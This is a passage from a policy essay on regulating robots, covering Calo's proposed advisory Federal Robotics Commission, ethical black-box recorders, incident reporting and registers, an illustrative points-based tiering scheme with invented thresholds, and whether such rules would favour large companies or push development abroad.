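Calo proposes a Federal Robotics Commission, arguing that the government can't keep borrowing NASA's engineers. In 2010, American regulators lacked the expertise to determine whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate by themselves, so they asked NASA. Its engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic cause, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after experts testified to flaws in its software.

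It would start with a few engineers and specialists in law and policy. They would advise agencies, legislators and courts, direct money to basic research, and bring companies and researchers together. They would not write binding rules, which Calo called premature in a later piece for Stanford CIS.

His best evidence is a mistake in Nevada's first law on autonomous vehicles, which covered any use of artificial intelligence in place of a human operator. That description fits automatic crash avoidance, so the law would have imposed heavy duties on ordinary cars already on sale. The legislature had to replace the law, though one engineer reading the draft might have caught the mistake.

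Critics replied that the government already had people working on robotics. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative and two groups in Congress. Calo concedes that existing bodies could do the job in theory, but he expects spreading expertise across them to make less sense as robots become more common.

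Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* raises a more serious doubt about whether a purely advisory body would stay advisory, given the history of government agencies. Calo's own paper supports this doubt. He cites the Federal Radio Commission, which grew into today's communications regulator, and he wants the "kernel" of an agency that could eventually regulate robots in earnest. That counts against the plan only for people who don't want such a regulator. Congress could write an expiry date into the law, so the commission would need a new vote to continue or gain powers.

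### Recorders, accident reports and registers

In 2017, the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and information about the robot's internal state. Perlo and colleagues want standards to require a similar device that keeps a record of the last few minutes before an accident, including the model's reasoning where possible.

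The video would be easy to store, since four cameras that each produce 4 megabits a second would fill about 1.2 gigabytes in ten minutes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the robot would be filming a family at home, and Perlo and colleagues point out that the recordings would give hackers something else to steal. Overwriting the video every ten minutes unless an accident occurs would help, but the robot has to detect the accident. If it hands a child a hot drink and rolls away, it may erase the evidence before the child is scalded.

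A much smaller log, with no video, would settle many disputes. It would record only the time, the software version, and whether a remote control, a stored routine or a model was directing the robot. In the museum and amusement-park cases in China, such a log would have largely settled who or what was in control. It would not show why a model produced a movement, which may remain unclear even with complete sensor data.

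Recorders help one investigation at a time, while accident reports let companies learn from each other's mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of dangerous situations from American pilots, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A robot maker might use a similar system to report incidents it would be unlikely to tell its customers about, such as a humanoid nearly falling on someone.

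Reports of serious injuries should not be confidential, because victims need the facts. If the law requires companies to report these injuries, someone also needs to check the reports. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. An investigator with access to the car's recordings could have caught the omission sooner, which is a good reason to require recorders and reporting together.

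Accident counts are much more useful when combined with the number of hours the robots ran. Liu proposes that large users, installers and platform companies file regular reports listing the robot and model version, the site, the tasks and the operating hours. Most of this information would be used to track effects on jobs. In his warehouse example, officials would start a review if robots' hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. He calls these thresholds illustrative. The reports in this example also include safety incidents, so they would provide an injury rate per operating hour, which no national record of factory robots does.

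Companies could manipulate the figures, or fear that rivals would learn how they run their warehouses. To address this, Liu proposes outside verification and publishing only sector totals. For safety purposes, a regulator could cut the form down to the version, hours and injuries.

Registration lets officials know which machines exist and whom to contact in a recall. China already has a register of humanoids, and the United States requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. Perlo and colleagues suggest that remote identification could help enforce limits on where a robot may operate. This has few drawbacks for a delivery robot on a pavement. A household humanoid that broadcast its position would alert burglars to an expensive machine and perhaps reveal which room it was in, so a private register makes more sense. Neither registration nor remote identification would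 stop an attacker who builds a drone from parts and leaves out the transmitter.

### How a tiered scheme might work

Most of these duties would be excessive for a toy and too weak for a weapon. The following scheme is only an illustration, with invented thresholds, of how a regulator could match them to the machine. A robot collects points for four properties:

- Energy: no points if a collision, fall or payload could release less than 10 joules, one point for 10 to 200, and two above that. A robot that may carry blades or hot liquids gets two points automatically.
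- Autonomy: one point if a model chooses which actions to take, and none if the robot does a single fixed task or a person steers it.
- Setting: one point if untrained people are within reach.
- Fleet size: one point if more than 1,000 machines run the same software, because one bad update or security flaw could affect all of them.

| Machine | Energy | Autonomy | Setting | Fleet size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
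| Metamachine module in a laboratory | 0 (5 J) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warehouse robot, 400 kg at 1.5 m/s | 2 (450 J) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Home humanoid, 35 kg | 2 (275 J in a fall) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Improvised armed drone with a pilot | 2 (explosive) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For a robot with a total of 0 or 1, the laboratory's ordinary safety rules would be enough. At 2 or 3, the manufacturer would do its own testing, register the model, provide security updates and report serious injuries. At 4 or 5, an independent laboratory would test the complete robot, which would also need a recorder, insurance, reports of its operating hours and an approved plan for updates.

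The scoring wrongly gives the armed drone the same total as the warehouse robot. The points measure how badly a machine could hurt someone by accident, but the drone's owner intends the harm. A regulator would have to exclude weapons from the scoring, forbid civilians to arm robots, and leave armed military robots to the laws of war and any treaty states can agree on.

The other results look more sensible. A one-off humanoid in a laboratory would score 3 and avoid the independent test. The warehouse robot would rise to 4 if a supermarket ran it among customers, so the supermarket would have to get it tested first. Companies could also try to evade any fixed threshold, for example by selling 999 robots with one version of the software and 999 with a slightly different one, so a regulator would need the power to count them together.

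### Would such rules favour large companies or drive robotics abroad?

Fixed costs favour large companies. If an independent test cost $500,000, a manufacturer that sold 50,000 humanoids would pay $10 per robot. One that sold 100 would pay $5,000 per robot, more than the cheapest humanoid cost in 2025. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licensing may protect established companies from competition.

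Liu's idea of scaling the burden to the size and risk of a deployment works well for paperwork but less well for safety tests, because a small company's robot can break a child's arm as easily as a large company's. A better answer is to keep the test and change who pays for it. A public laboratory could charge per robot sold, and a start-up that bought a certified base or safety processor would need to test only what it had added.

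To address the fear that developers will leave, Liu proposes basing the duties on where a company sells or uses the robot. A company that moved its factory to another country would still have to meet the same rules to reach the same customers. However, it could launch elsewhere first and gain experience there, so consumers in the stricter country would wait longer.

Calo fears that other nations will overtake the United States in this kind of competition. But he also notes that Google lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably to be sure that they were legal. China has written more rules for humanoids than any other large market, and its industry has kept growing, although most of those rules are still voluntary. Clear duties seem less likely to drive companies away than long uncertainty about what the duties will be.

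The objection is much stronger for work that doesn't depend on customers. A laboratory that studies self-reproducing robots has no customers to lose if it moves to a country without containment rules. An army that develops autonomous weapons for its own use has no customers to lose either. For both, national rules would need agreement among the main countries doing the work, and the talks in Geneva show how slowly countries reach such agreement.
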